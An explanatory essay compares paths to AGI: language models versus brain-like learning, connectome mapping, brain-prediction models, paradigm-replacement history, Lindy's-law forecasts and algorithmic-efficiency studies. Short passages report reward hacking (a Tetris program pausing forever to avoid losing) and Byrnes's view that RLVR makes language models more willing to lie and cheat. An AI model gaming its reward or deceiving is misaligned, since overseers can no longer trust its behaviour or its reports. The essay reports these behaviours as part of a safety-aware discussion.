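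Byrnes's preferred category E would probably branch off earlier, because he doesn't think the brain's networks are deep. He concedes that experts disagree about whether this difference matters.

The tree shows that developers have options between keeping language models and starting from nothing, but it leaves out the way separate AI methods can merge. The chatbots of 2022, for example, combined the transformer with reinforcement learning, which had developed separately for decades. If someone added Sutton's OaK to a language model, the result would descend from both, and the date of its latest common ancestor with GPT-6 Astra wouldn't show how it learned.

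Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses a similar image in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*. She would rather ask whether we are on "a good branch of the tech tree" than how far the current paradigm can go. Since GPT-1, developers have made models bigger, changed their architecture and data, and then added reasoning and agents, and she considers all of this the same branch or a similar one. On this view, continual learning could be one more addition, and AGI could be a language model with several added parts. The weakness of this view is that almost any success could count for the language-model branch if its developers made the changes one at a time.

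The phrase "language models won't reach AGI" also runs several claims together. A commenter on Byrnes's 2023 post separated three of them:

- Today's transformer language models won't reach AGI just by getting bigger.
- A transformer trained to predict language won't reach AGI, but one trained on other data or for another objective will.
- A language model built on the transformer won't reach AGI, but one with a different architecture or training process will.

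V-JEPA 2 is a transformer but not a language model, some language models aren't transformers, and AlphaZero is a deep-learning system that is neither. Showing that predicting text is a bad objective is therefore not an argument against transformers, let alone against deep learning.

Even the gap in learning ability might come from training settings. The essayist Gwern Branwen speculates in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that ordinary neural networks could perform more like humans if developers made them much larger than the data require, changed the weights in bigger steps and discouraged memorization more strongly. If this worked on a language model, the model would learn more like a person but would still get its knowledge from human text.

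A system might also change from one kind to the other after release. In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes returned to his sealed box of language models. To build new sciences, the models would need some way to decide which ideas to keep. He argued that as they kept the useful ones, pretraining would matter less, until everything they could do came from that selection. If a future version managed this, it would gradually become something other than a language model while in the box, and nobody could say exactly when it changed.

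### Why the source of competence still matters

The distinction between the two kinds of AGI is useful even if there is no sharp line between them. Byrnes thinks an AI can do impressive things in only two ways that work in practice. It can imitate people, or it can pursue a goal by searching for actions that would achieve it, which he calls consequentialism. He thinks only imitation limits how capable an AI can become.

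Byrnes illustrates the difference with someone watching a man called Ahmed stand in line for ice cream. The observer learns that people who stand there get ice cream, but joins the line only if they want some or want to fit in. In pretraining, by contrast, a model that learns to predict what Ahmed would do next also learns to do it. The V-JEPA 2 robot uses what it learned from video to plan rather than imitate. In this respect it resembles Byrnes's brain-like AGI, although it has no reward signal and did little of its learning from its own experience.

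Byrnes also expects the two sources to produce different behavior. A model that imitates people picks up many of their habits and values along with their skills. A reinforcement learner gets its aims from a reward function, which programmers have to write, and it may satisfy that function in a way they never intended. One Tetris-playing program paused the game forever to avoid losing. Cohen and Hutter make a similar distinction in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, arguing that advanced imitation learners probably wouldn't cause human extinction, even if some other algorithms would.

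The 2026 agents are not pure imitators, though, so it isn't clear how far Cohen and Hutter's conclusion applies to them. Byrnes thinks RLVR makes language models more competent but also more willing to lie and cheat, a view he bases partly on heavy users' reports about early reasoning models. If he is right, knowing how much reinforcement learning shaped a system is more useful than knowing which of the two kinds it is. The starting point may matter too. The reader who objected to his evidence on pretraining suggested that a language model could come to pursue goals through reinforcement learning but keep human-like goals, because it began by imitating people.

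Other criteria matter for other decisions. If a model's weights are fixed, a safety test from last week still applies because the network hasn't changed, while a system that learns on the job may have figured out something new since the test. The amount of data and computation a system needs affects how many groups could build it.

The division also affects policy. In 2023, Byrnes thought a pause in training ever-larger models was probably good if transformative AI would come from A or B, maybe good if it would come from C, and probably counterproductive otherwise. He reasoned that researchers who couldn't scale up would spend more effort on new algorithms. A commenter replied that better language models speed up that research too, so a pause could also delay a new paradigm. Byrnes agreed that there were considerations on both sides and said he wasn't very confident in his answer.

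### A question that a forecaster could resolve

A forecasting question needs to rely on facts that judges can check. Companies keep records of how they trained each network, but nobody can measure what share of its competence came from text without choosing a disputed formula. A forecasting site could therefore ask:

> Which kind of AI system will be the first to pass this test before January 1, 2051? An independent panel chooses 100 jobs that people do at a computer, ten of which depend on rules or concepts that the panel has invented and kept off the internet. For each job, the system gets the same materials and the same three months as a newly hired professional, and nobody steers it. It passes if blind judges find its work at least as good as the typical new hire's in 90 jobs, including at least eight of the ten that depend on invented rules or concepts.

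The panel would then inspect the training records and choose one of four answers:

- **Language-model-based:** The network that chooses the system's words and actions began as a model pretrained to predict human text or other human data. The system still passes after the panel removes any learned part that began differently.
- **Brain-like:** The developers never trained the network that chooses actions to reproduce what people wrote or did. The system learns a world model, plans with it to get reward, and keeps changing its weights during use. It passes without a language model's help.
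- **Mixed or other:** A system passes but fits neither description.
- **None:** No system passes in time.

The deadline covers Byrnes's whole range of 5 to 25 years from 2025. The question sets no conditions on the use of neuroscience or the amount of data. It also allows a brain-like system to read books, because a rule against learning from human text would disqualify the human brain. If Sutton built OaK without pretraining and it passed, it would count as brain-like even if he had never studied neuroscience.

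Some of the choices are debatable. Removing a part might break a system that could learn to work without it, so the developers should get a few months to retrain the rest before the panel tests it again. A language model that had learned on its own for decades would still count as language-model-based, however little of its pretraining remained. That label could be misleading, but the panel can look up how training began and has no agreed way to measure how much pretraining still influences the system.

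None of the four systems in the earlier table would pass the test today. If they did, the frontier agent and the language model with test-time updates would count as language-model-based. AlphaZero would count as "mixed or other" because its weights are fixed and its makers gave it the rules. The V-JEPA 2 robot would also be "mixed or other" because it has no reward. People who expect AGI to be a language model with extra parts would have to decide whether the language model could pass without those parts.

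The panel can test only systems it knows about, and Byrnes expects nobody to deploy brain-like AGI before it is superintelligent. The developers would therefore need to keep dated copies of the system so that the panel could work out afterwards when the system could first have passed.

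## Whether progress in neuroscience sets the pace

Slow progress in neuroscience wouldn't necessarily delay brain-like AGI, because developers could build it without studying brains. One way to build it is simulation, in which developers map an entire brain, measure how its cells behave, and run a copy on a computer. Another is extraction, in which neuroscientists work out the brain's learning algorithm and programmers write it as ordinary software. The last is reinvention, in which machine-learning researchers arrive at much the same algorithm through their own experiments, without new brain data, as Sutton hopes to do.

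Only simulation has to wait for further laboratory work in neuroscience. Extraction needs enough evidence to pick out the right theory, and people disagree about whether that evidence already exists. Reinvention could succeed as early as next year without any further neuroscience research. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects progress toward AGI to come from researchers who experiment with toy models and post their papers and code online. That work could be extraction or reinvention, but not simulation.

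### How much of a brain anyone has mapped

A connectome is a map of every neuron and every synapse that connects them. The standard way to make one is to cut the tissue into extremely thin slices and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software then follows each cell from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit-fly connectome, according to *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), an article on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter.

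| Nervous system | Map published | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 1986 | 302 | About 7,000 |
| Brain of an adult female fruit fly (FlyWire) | 2024 | 139,255 | About 50 million |
| One cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex (MICrONS) | 2025 | Over 200,000 cells, not all of them neurons | 523 million |
| Whole mouse brain | Not yet | About 70 million | Probably hundreds of billions |
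| Whole human brain | Not yet | About 86 billion | Probably 100 trillion or more |

The MICrONS sample is about a five-hundredth of a mouse brain. Before slicing it, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they can compare a cell's activity with its connections. Janelia Research Campus' later *Male CNS Connectome* covers about 166,000 neurons across a male fly's brain and nerve cord. The $19 million project that Bock began in 2026 is meant to spread the technology to more areas of biology, but it won't map a whole mouse brain.

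The best-known estimates of what it would cost to map a mouse brain's connections come from Adam Marblestone, who runs the nonprofit Convergent Research and used to work on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team. He told Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that a Wellcome Trust report put the first mouse connectome at several billion dollars. E11 Bio, one of his organization's projects, hopes to use optical microscopes to cut that to the low tens of millions. A human brain is about 1,000 times bigger, so even at $10 million to $30 million per mouse brain, mapping one human brain would cost $10 billion to $30 billion.

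Marblestone cites the human genome as a precedent. The first one cost about $3 billion, and he said the price then fell roughly a million-fold in ten years because companies found ways to read many fragments at once. Brains may be harder to map. FlyWire took about 33 person-years of corrections, because software sometimes loses a thin branch or joins two cells together. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, which would mean over 16,000 person-years at the same rate. Better software should cut this enormously, but nobody can say when. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) revisited forecasts neuroscientists published in 2014 and concluded that "we are very bad at predicting exponential technology".

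When Patel asked whether this was practical within ten years, Marblestone said it would take a really big push and funding in the low billions of dollars. That puts a whole mouse brain around the mid-2030s if the work is funded, and a human brain later. He conceded that the work wouldn't matter much in a scenario like *AI 2027*. If language models reach AGI by 2030, simulation has practically no chance of coming first. It could probably do so only if language models stalled for well over a decade.

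### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Biologists have had the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans for 40 years, and Marblestone still lists simulating a worm from the bottom up as a goal the field should pursue. The diagram shows which cells connect, but not how strongly each synapse acts, how each cell responds to its inputs, or what the chemicals drifting between cells do. Some of the missing information may not be in the synapses. When an animal learns to blink just before a puff of air, certain cells in the cerebellum seem to store the delay between the cue and the puff in the cell body. Marblestone regards this as an exception and thinks learning mostly changes connections.

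E11's method leaves the tissue intact enough to wash and label, so it can also show which molecules are at each synapse. Marblestone said this isn't the same as knowing how strong the synapses are, or being able to simulate the brain. Researchers would also have to record activity and train a model to predict it from the structure. Researchers are getting better at combining these measurements. In June 2026, People's Daily Online reported that Chinese scientists had measured the gene expression, shape and function of the same single neurons, which previously had to be studied separately.

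For extraction, the worst omission is the learning rule, because a map is a snapshot. Suppose a synapse has strength w = 0.5 and its input is x = 1, so the receiving cell's output is y = wx = 0.5. One possible rule strengthens the synapse whenever both cells are active:

Δw = ηxy

Another compares the output with a target t and reduces the error:

Δw = η(t − y)x

With η = 0.2 and t = 1, both rules raise w from 0.5 to 0.6. One step later, the first rule gives 0.72 and the second gives 0.68. If the updates continue, w grows without limit under the first rule but settles at 1 under the second. A map made when w was 0.6 would fit either rule, even though they are very different ways to learn.

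Patel also asked why reading a brain's connections would help, when engineers can read every weight in a language model and still can't really explain why it is intelligent. Marblestone answered that we can usefully describe a language model by its architecture, learning rule, starting weights and training data. He wants the same kind of description for the brain, and doesn't need to know how anyone's cortex represents the Golden Gate Bridge. Patel pointed out that we know those things about language models only because we built them. Marblestone replied that a connectome supplies a huge number of constraints on theories. The error-correcting rule in the example above, for instance, needs some way to deliver t − y to the synapse, and a map could show that no suitable wiring exists. This is a good reason to want a map, but the constraints help only if somebody has already thought of the right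 theory.

### Old data without an agreed outline

Researchers have many theories of the cortex. Some think it approximates backpropagation, though they disagree about what it would be training itself to do. *Brain-AI convergence* proposes that the cortex and the cerebellum both learn by predicting the future from past inputs, and that layers of attention make the human cortex resemble a transformer. Marblestone suggests that any area of cortex can predict any part of its input from any other part. A language model is built to predict the next token from earlier ones, while a cortex like this could just as easily fill in a missing beginning or infer a sight from a sound. If the cortex resembles a transformer, language models may already have most of what matters. They may lack something basic if Marblestone is right, though he allows that different training might supply it.

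Researchers can't tell from the existing data which of these theories is right, partly because the unknowns depend on one another. A recording that seems to contradict a learning rule might fit it if the brain areas connect differently than researchers assumed. Marblestone said neuroscientists don't even know whether the prefrontal cortex connects to hearing areas the same way it connects to visual areas. They usually study such questions one custom experiment at a time, which is very slow. He also blamed academic incentives, because a speculative synthesis of other people's results is hard to publish or to assign to a graduate student.

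Some neuroscientists think the theories use the wrong concepts. György Buzsáki argues that most of the field's vocabulary came from psychology and AI, and that researchers should derive new terms from the brain. In The Transmitter's *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?* (2026), a podcast episode from December, two neuroscientists and a philosopher were still debating whether brains "compute" cognition.

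Byrnes calls the 100,000 or so existing papers a "neuroscience overhang", which he expects to speed up the work once someone has the outline. But neuroscientists have studied the cortex's repeating structure since the 1950s and haven't found the outline, even with those papers available. Byrnes himself notes that decades of work and billions of dollars haven't been enough. Both points can be true, because the overhang would speed up only the work that comes after someone finds the outline. It doesn't help predict when that will happen, which accounts for most of the uncertainty in his forecast.

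The history of dopamine gives his claim some support. Around 1990, Wolfram Schultz's group found that dopamine neurons in monkeys began to fire at a light that predicted juice instead of at the juice itself, which was puzzling if dopamine signaled pleasure. Peter Dayan, Read Montague and others already knew temporal-difference learning from the 1980s and recognized its error signal in the recordings. The match, which Schultz, Dayan and Montague published in 1997, suddenly made sense of years of confusing data. But dopamine is a fairly simple signal, and the idea that explained it came from outside neuroscience. If the cortex follows the same pattern, neuroscientists will recognize its algorithm only after somebody has reinvented it.

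### Rewards that evolution wrote

Marblestone suspects that AI lacks the right rewards. AI developers like mathematically simple objectives, such as predicting the next token. He thinks the brain may have evolved many specific ones, which switch on in different areas at different ages and give a child something like a curriculum. This could help explain how people learn so much from so little. These reward rules could also fit in the genome, because each might take only a line of computer code, and a thousand such lines take up little space.

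The difficulty is that genes can't refer to things an animal learns about later. Marblestone borrows a solution from Byrnes, who calls the brain's mostly hardwired part the steering subsystem. Spiders show how it would work:

1. An innate circuit detects something small and dark skittering towards the body and triggers a flinch.
2. Another group of neurons learns to predict the flinch a moment before it happens, using whatever the cortex knows.
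3. The cortex has a general concept of spiders, so hearing "there's a spider on your back" activates the same predictor.
4. The steering subsystem uses the prediction in its rewards, and the person learns to avoid situations that no gene describes.

Shame or the wish to impress an expert could work similarly. As evidence, Marblestone cites surveys of mouse brain cells that found far more odd, specialized cell types in the steering regions than in the cortex, as we would expect if genes wire up the rewards in detail while the cortex learns. The surveys don't show what those cells do, so the evidence is only suggestive.

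Marblestone doesn't claim that these rewards are necessary for general intelligence. If they are, reinvention gets harder, because researchers would have to guess what evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find. Describing Byrnes's view, Marblestone said that a system probably needs only a few drives, such as curiosity, to become very capable, but many more to have human-like ethics. A system that starts as a pretrained language model might need even fewer. So the main reason to study the steering subsystem is to make brain-like AGI safe, and a team that didn't care about safety could skip most of that work.

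He is also less sure than Byrnes that language models will fail. He told Patel that he has no strong claim that they can't reach AGI, only a feeling that they are "weirdly different from all this brain stuff", and he hasn't worked on AI since they became popular. He guessed that AGI was around ten years away.

### Models that predict a brain's responses

Some laboratories are training neural networks on brain recordings without waiting for a theory of how the brain works. Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* describes how Andreas Tolias and colleagues recorded mice watching action movies and built a "digital twin" of the mouse visual cortex, which can predict how its neurons would respond to new images. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) reports that Meta trained a similar model of the human brain, TRIBE v2, on more than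 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people, and that it predicts responses to new videos, sounds and text several times as accurately as older linear models.

TRIBE's accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each doubling of the data improves accuracy by about the same amount. Meta's researchers take this as a sign that accuracy hasn't reached its ceiling, but it also means that the data needed for further gains grows quickly. If going from 500 hours to 1,000 added one point, another ten points would take about a million hours. Stanford plans to spend five years collecting data for its own human model, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), so collection would last until about 2031.

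In November 2026, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether such models explain anything and whether understanding the brain also requires modeling the body. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that they planned to continue in person at the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting. Several teams, including Meta, Stanford and Neuralink, are putting tens of millions of dollars into these models.

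Serre and Pavlick argue in *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) that accurate predictions don't guarantee understanding, and that the hard part is linking a model's computations to the brain's mechanisms. As Pavlick said in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026), "You can’t explain one black box with another black box." The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* raises a further concern, that these models may have too many parameters to reduce to simple, explainable laws like Newton's.

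There is also evidence that a model can predict brain activity without working like a brain. Researchers usually test whether a vision network's units can predict the activity of neurons. Kohitij Kar's team at York University also tested whether neurons can predict the activity of the units, and found that parts of the networks had no good counterpart in the brain, according to the Ukrainian site Futuro.

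Defenders can answer that researchers can rewind a model or switch off any unit in it at will, which nobody can do with a brain. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, recommends treating AI models as biologists treat flies, as imperfect stand-ins to experiment on. Researchers can also use competing models to choose which experiments to run on people. If two models predict responses to ordinary images equally well, researchers can search for an image on which the models disagree and show it to a person. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte discusses the value of such disagreements in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models of the Brain?* (2026).

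On the race to AGI, the critics have the stronger argument so far. A digital twin learns how an adult brain responds to a film, which needn't include how that brain would change over a year of studying chemistry. TRIBE's data are also very coarse, since a single point in a brain scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Even a perfect version would predict the scan of someone having a good idea without being able to have the idea. Such models could speed up extraction by helping neuroscientists reject wrong theories, but they won't reveal the brain's learning algorithm by themselves.

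Neuroscience could also bring language-model-based AGI closer if brain data helped language models learn better. Marblestone described an old proposal to train an AI to predict both the usual labels and people's brain activity, so that it represents cats and dogs more as people do. Toneva's article describes "brain-tuning", which adjusts a pretrained language model to match recorded brain activity.

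### What AI has borrowed from the brain

Neural networks began as a theory of the nervous system. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) recounts how, in 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as on-off switches and showed that networks of them could do simple logic.

Computer vision is the best example of AI later borrowing from neuroscience. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in a cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge at a certain angle in one small spot, and others that respond to the same edge anywhere in a wider area. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built a network that alternated between layers of these two types. By 1989, Yann LeCun had trained a related network with backpropagation to read handwritten digits, and the breakthrough came in 2012 with AlexNet, which used the same basic design. The neuroscience was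 therefore ready about 50 years before the breakthrough, which had to wait for training methods, data and fast chips.

Neuroscience has contributed much less to language models. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Middlebrooks (2024) that transformers are "almost a counter-example to the successes of NeuroAI", since they look very little like anything he expects to find in a brain. Renato Duarte analyzed citations between the two fields for The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026). He found that AI researchers mostly take classical concepts from neuroscience, while neuroscientists mostly take tools from AI, and he writes that neuroscience has contributed "surprisingly little" to how recent AI works. Citations are a rough measure, because engineers can use an idea without citing it, but the history of the transformer supports the same conclusion.

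MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) was the most direct attempt to change this. A US intelligence research agency started the program in 2016 to improve machine learning by studying the cortex, but by the time the map came out in 2025, language models had transformed AI without it. In slides presented at the National Academies, someone who worked on the project asks why it didn't have a bigger impact on AI. The presenter says costly experiments have been much less useful to the people building large models than ideas from neuroscience, which anyone can test cheaply in software.

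This record suggests that neuroscience won't set the pace for reinvention, but it covers only the problems that machine learning has solved. If Byrnes is right that the cortex uses a more powerful algorithm, which researchers have missed despite decades of tinkering, new brain data could help far more in finding it than such data did in building language models.

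## How fast earlier AI methods were replaced

If machine-learning researchers reinvent the brain's algorithm without help from neuroscience, the timing depends on how often they find a better method and how quickly everyone else switches to it. The leading method has changed several times since 2012.

| New method | What it replaced | First paper | First clear win | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
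| Deep networks for recognizing images | Hand-designed image features | 1989 | 2012 | 2014 |
| Neural machine translation | Statistical translation, phrase by phrase | 2013 | 2015 | 2017 |
| Transformers for language | Recurrent networks | 2017 | 2017 | 2019 |
| Diffusion models for making images | Generative adversarial networks | 2015 | 2021 | 2022 |
| Reasoning models | Language models that answer immediately | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |

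A recurrent network processes text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a transformer can use every earlier token directly. A generative adversarial network trains one network to make images that a second network, trained to detect fakes, classifies as real. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step.

Some of these dates are debatable; the history of image recognition, for example, could start with Fukushima's 1980 network instead of LeCun's 1989 one. But other reasonable choices wouldn't change the main pattern. Each new method took over within about two years of clearly beating the old one, while the time from its first paper to that win ranged from a few months to 23 years. If another method clearly beats language models, language models will probably lose their lead quickly, but these cases hardly help us predict when that will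 happen.

The four later methods are all deep networks, and reasoning models are language models with more training. If the next big change also builds on language models, it will help them reach AGI first.

A list of successful methods also leaves out those that never took over. In 2017 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues introduced capsule networks, in which groups of neurons represent the position and angle of an object's parts as well as their presence. Capsule networks did well on handwritten digits but never matched ordinary networks on large photo datasets. Spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses as real neurons do, can save energy on special chips, but they have never led the field in accuracy despite decades of research. Jeff Hawkins started the company Numenta in 2005 to build AI from a theory of the cortex, and its approach hasn't displaced deep learning either.

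State-space models have done better. They compress earlier text into a summary of fixed size, so they need much less computation than a transformer to process long texts. But they are worse at recalling details, and developers often combine them with transformer layers instead of replacing the transformer.

Capsule networks, spiking neural networks and Numenta's methods all took ideas from the brain and failed to take over, so resembling the brain doesn't guarantee success. These failures may not be final. In 2005, 16 years after LeCun's paper, convolutional networks would also have counted as a failure. Researchers publish thousands of ideas, so any particular one is very unlikely to take over, even if the chance that one of them will is fairly high.

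### Estimating the wait from the length of an era

In his Astral Codex Ten essay on new paradigms, Scott Alexander estimates the wait for the next change as big as the transformer from a single number, the time since the last one. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If an era has lasted s years, the chance that it lasts at least t more is

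s/(s + t)

The rule assumes that we aren't observing the era at a special moment. If we are equally likely to be at any point in it, there is a 25% chance that we are in its last quarter. For an era that has lasted nine years, that would mean less than three years remain, because nine is three quarters of twelve.

The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote in May 2026. The chance that its era lasts at least nine more years is 9/18, or 50%, so the median wait for a successor is nine years. The chance that it lasts at least three more is 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of a successor within three years. Alexander points out that people who expect AGI from language models think it will take about three years, so someone who thinks AGI requires a new paradigm can't conclude that it is far away.

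Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, derives the same rule in another way. Suppose an era has a constant risk k of ending, but nobody knows k, and every value from 0 to K is equally likely. Averaged over all these values, the chance that the era lasts t years is

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt)

When Kt is large, this is very close to 1/(Kt). An era that has already lasted s years then has an s/(s + t) chance of lasting another t years. This chance rises with s because survival is evidence that k was low, even if the era doesn't become more secure with age.

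The answer depends heavily on which earlier change we count from. These are the results for four of the changes on Alexander's own list:

| Last change of the same size | Years since, in 2026 | 25% chance of another within | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
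| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |

We can't use the rule to choose a row, because the choice depends on how different AGI has to be from a language model. Byrnes, who doubts that the brain's networks are deep in the engineers' sense, might have to use one of the last two rows.

The risk may also change over time, so Ord extends the derivation to a risk that rises or falls as a power of time. If the risk rises in proportion to the era's age, perhaps because more researchers keep joining the field, the median remaining wait for a nine-year-old era drops from nine years to 3.7. If it falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the era's age, because people find the easy ideas first, the median rises to 27 years. Alexander thinks these two effects have roughly canceled out in most fields. He expects AI to move faster than the rule predicts, since the number of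 AI researchers has grown quickly and AI may soon do some of the research.

The rule also works best for someone who knows nothing else. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander recommends it for "conditions of true ignorance" and applies it to the scaling of AI since 2019. It gives the trend a median of seven more years and a 22% chance of ending within two. He admits that he doesn't know what the probability distribution behind this figure would mean for AI. Applied to both scaling and the transformer, the rule predicts that scaling will probably last until about 2033 and that the transformer's successor will probably appear by about 2035. These predictions don't help much in deciding which kind of AGI would come first.

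Alexander dates the transformer era from the first transformer paper, so to be consistent he should end it with the first paper on the transformer's successor. People may not recognize that paper's importance for years. Diffusion models took six years to clearly outperform competing methods, so the transformer's successor may already be a few years old.

### A race between language models and a new idea

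To combine Alexander's rule with a forecast for language models, suppose the models have a constant monthly chance of reaching AGI, with a median of three years. The chance that they haven't reached it after t years is then 2^(−t/3). Suppose also that the new idea arrives independently of them, following the rule with s = 9. The new idea comes first if language models haven't reached AGI when it arrives.

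| When the new idea arrives | Chance that it arrives then | Average chance that language models are still short of AGI | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 3 years | 25% | 74.5% | 18.6% |
| In 3 to 6 years | 15% | 37.0% | 5.5% |
| In 6 to 9 years | 10% | 18.4% | 1.8% |
| After more than 9 years | 50% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The last column adds up to about 27%. (The exact answer is the integral of 9/(9 + t)² × 2^(−t/3) over all future times t.)

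Now suppose there is a chance p that language models never reach AGI. In that case the new idea is certain to come first, because under the rule it always arrives eventually, though perhaps not for a century. The total is

p + (1 − p) × 27%

If p is 50%, this comes to 50% + 13.5%, or about 64%.

| Chance that language models never reach AGI | New idea first, counting from the transformer | New idea first, counting from deep learning |
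|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27% | 19% |
| 10% | 34% | 27% |
| 30% | 49% | 43% |
| 50% | 64% | 59% |
| 80% | 85% | 84% |

Counting from deep learning instead of the transformer lowers the result by less than ten percentage points, while raising p from 10% to 80% adds more than 50 points. So the result depends much less on the history of past methods than on whether language models can reach AGI, and the calculation assumes an answer to that question.

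A new idea would also need time to be developed into AGI. ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer. If the new idea needed five years of development, language models would have only a 31% chance of not having reached AGI by then, and the 27% would fall to 8.5%. With p at 50%, the total would be 54% instead of 64%.

The idea also doesn't have to be brain-like. If one in three such ideas were brain-like (an invented figure), the 54% would fall to 18% for brain-like AGI.

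The two arrival times are probably not independent. Alexander expects companies to avoid risky new paradigms while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, he thinks they would spend a few months trying existing proposals, then resume scaling with whichever one worked. A new idea would then come sooner if language models stalled and later if they kept improving, which makes p even more important.

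### Rare large changes or many small ones

How quickly a new method could catch up also depends on how language models became so efficient. If their efficiency came from thousands of small discoveries, a completely different method might need thousands of its own. If it came mostly from a few big changes, a new method could catch up much faster.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, so the computation needed for a given result halved about every eight months. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of this gain. They ran tests called ablations on a small transformer with 3.6 million weights, replacing one modern component at a time with an older alternative and measuring how much more computation the model needed to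 reach the same loss.

| Modern component | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Newer way of keeping the network's internal numbers in range | 1.87 times |
| Newer rule for adjusting the weights | 1.67 times |
| Newer way of marking each token's position | 1.44 times |
| Newer function for each unit's output | 1.17 times |
| Newer schedule for the size of training steps | Less than 1.05 times |

These gains don't simply multiply. Reverting four components together made only a 1.33-fold difference, while multiplying their separate effects would give 3.55-fold. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T.

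The big gains came from changes that matter more at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded them, at a range of small sizes. They then fitted each with a curve:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can avoid, A is a constant and C is the amount of computation. The exponent α was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so transformers improve faster as computation increases. The transformer's advantage is how many times as much computation an LSTM needs to reach the same loss, and it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computation. It grew from about 8 times to 29 times in the experiments, and extending the curves to the computation available in 2017 gives about 77 times.

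Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 scale, replacing LSTMs with transformers made training 352 times as efficient. Companies had also been training models that were too large on too little text, and fixing this, known as the Chinchilla correction, contributed another factor of 3.7. The other changes they counted contributed a factor of 2.6. Together, these changes made training about 3,360 times as efficient. The first two account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, which is appropriate because the factors multiply.

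The same series of models seems to get 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but doesn't improve at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. Much of the apparently steady progress therefore came from one discovery, the transformer, which was introduced in 2017 and became more valuable as companies used more computation.

The exact factors are very uncertain. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million weights, and the 2023 figures extrapolate far beyond it. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could range from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still matched the measurements at one point. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, calls the extrapolation heroic but agrees that a few scale-dependent changes probably explain much of his own earlier estimate. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds another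 likely example, mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their parts for each token. Gundlach and colleagues assigned these models a constant factor of 2, but later research found that they bring gains of 7 to 20 times, which grow with scale.

Byrnes discussed these results in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026). He thinks that apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He checked this against nanochat, Karpathy's small imitation of ChatGPT. Karpathy used it to match GPT-2 for $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold drop could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from running them more efficiently on the chips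 and 8 from better data. He made up these figures to show that his view is consistent with the total, so they aren't independent evidence for that view.

Byrnes forecasts that the last stretch to superintelligence will take at most 30 person-years. This is more plausible if researchers usually get close to the best possible efficiency soon after they find the right basic method. If they normally need thousands of person-years of small improvements, his estimate looks much too low. Byrnes thinks the history of language models weakly supports the first view, but he warns that he has never trained a language model himself.

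Commenters objected that Gundlach and colleagues tested only a handful of changes, while the published recipes of recent Chinese models contain dozens more, including a new optimizer that may double efficiency alone. One of the paper's researchers replied that these changes came after the period they studied. Another commenter thought reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) should count as an efficiency gain, since a small model trained with it can beat a much larger one trained without it. Byrnes lists RLVR separately, as an important change that a single efficiency figure can't capture. The commenter's way of counting is better for predicting how often the field makes a big leap, because it adds a second large change within a decade.

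Small improvements to the training data matter more than small improvements to the models. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that newer models do better largely because developers stopped training them on random web pages and started giving them material aimed at what people test. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han measured this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took the public training recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models with combinations of them, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Patel and Han caution that careful selection of data may help large models less, and that many changes to the models mainly allow developers to use more computation without training breaking down.

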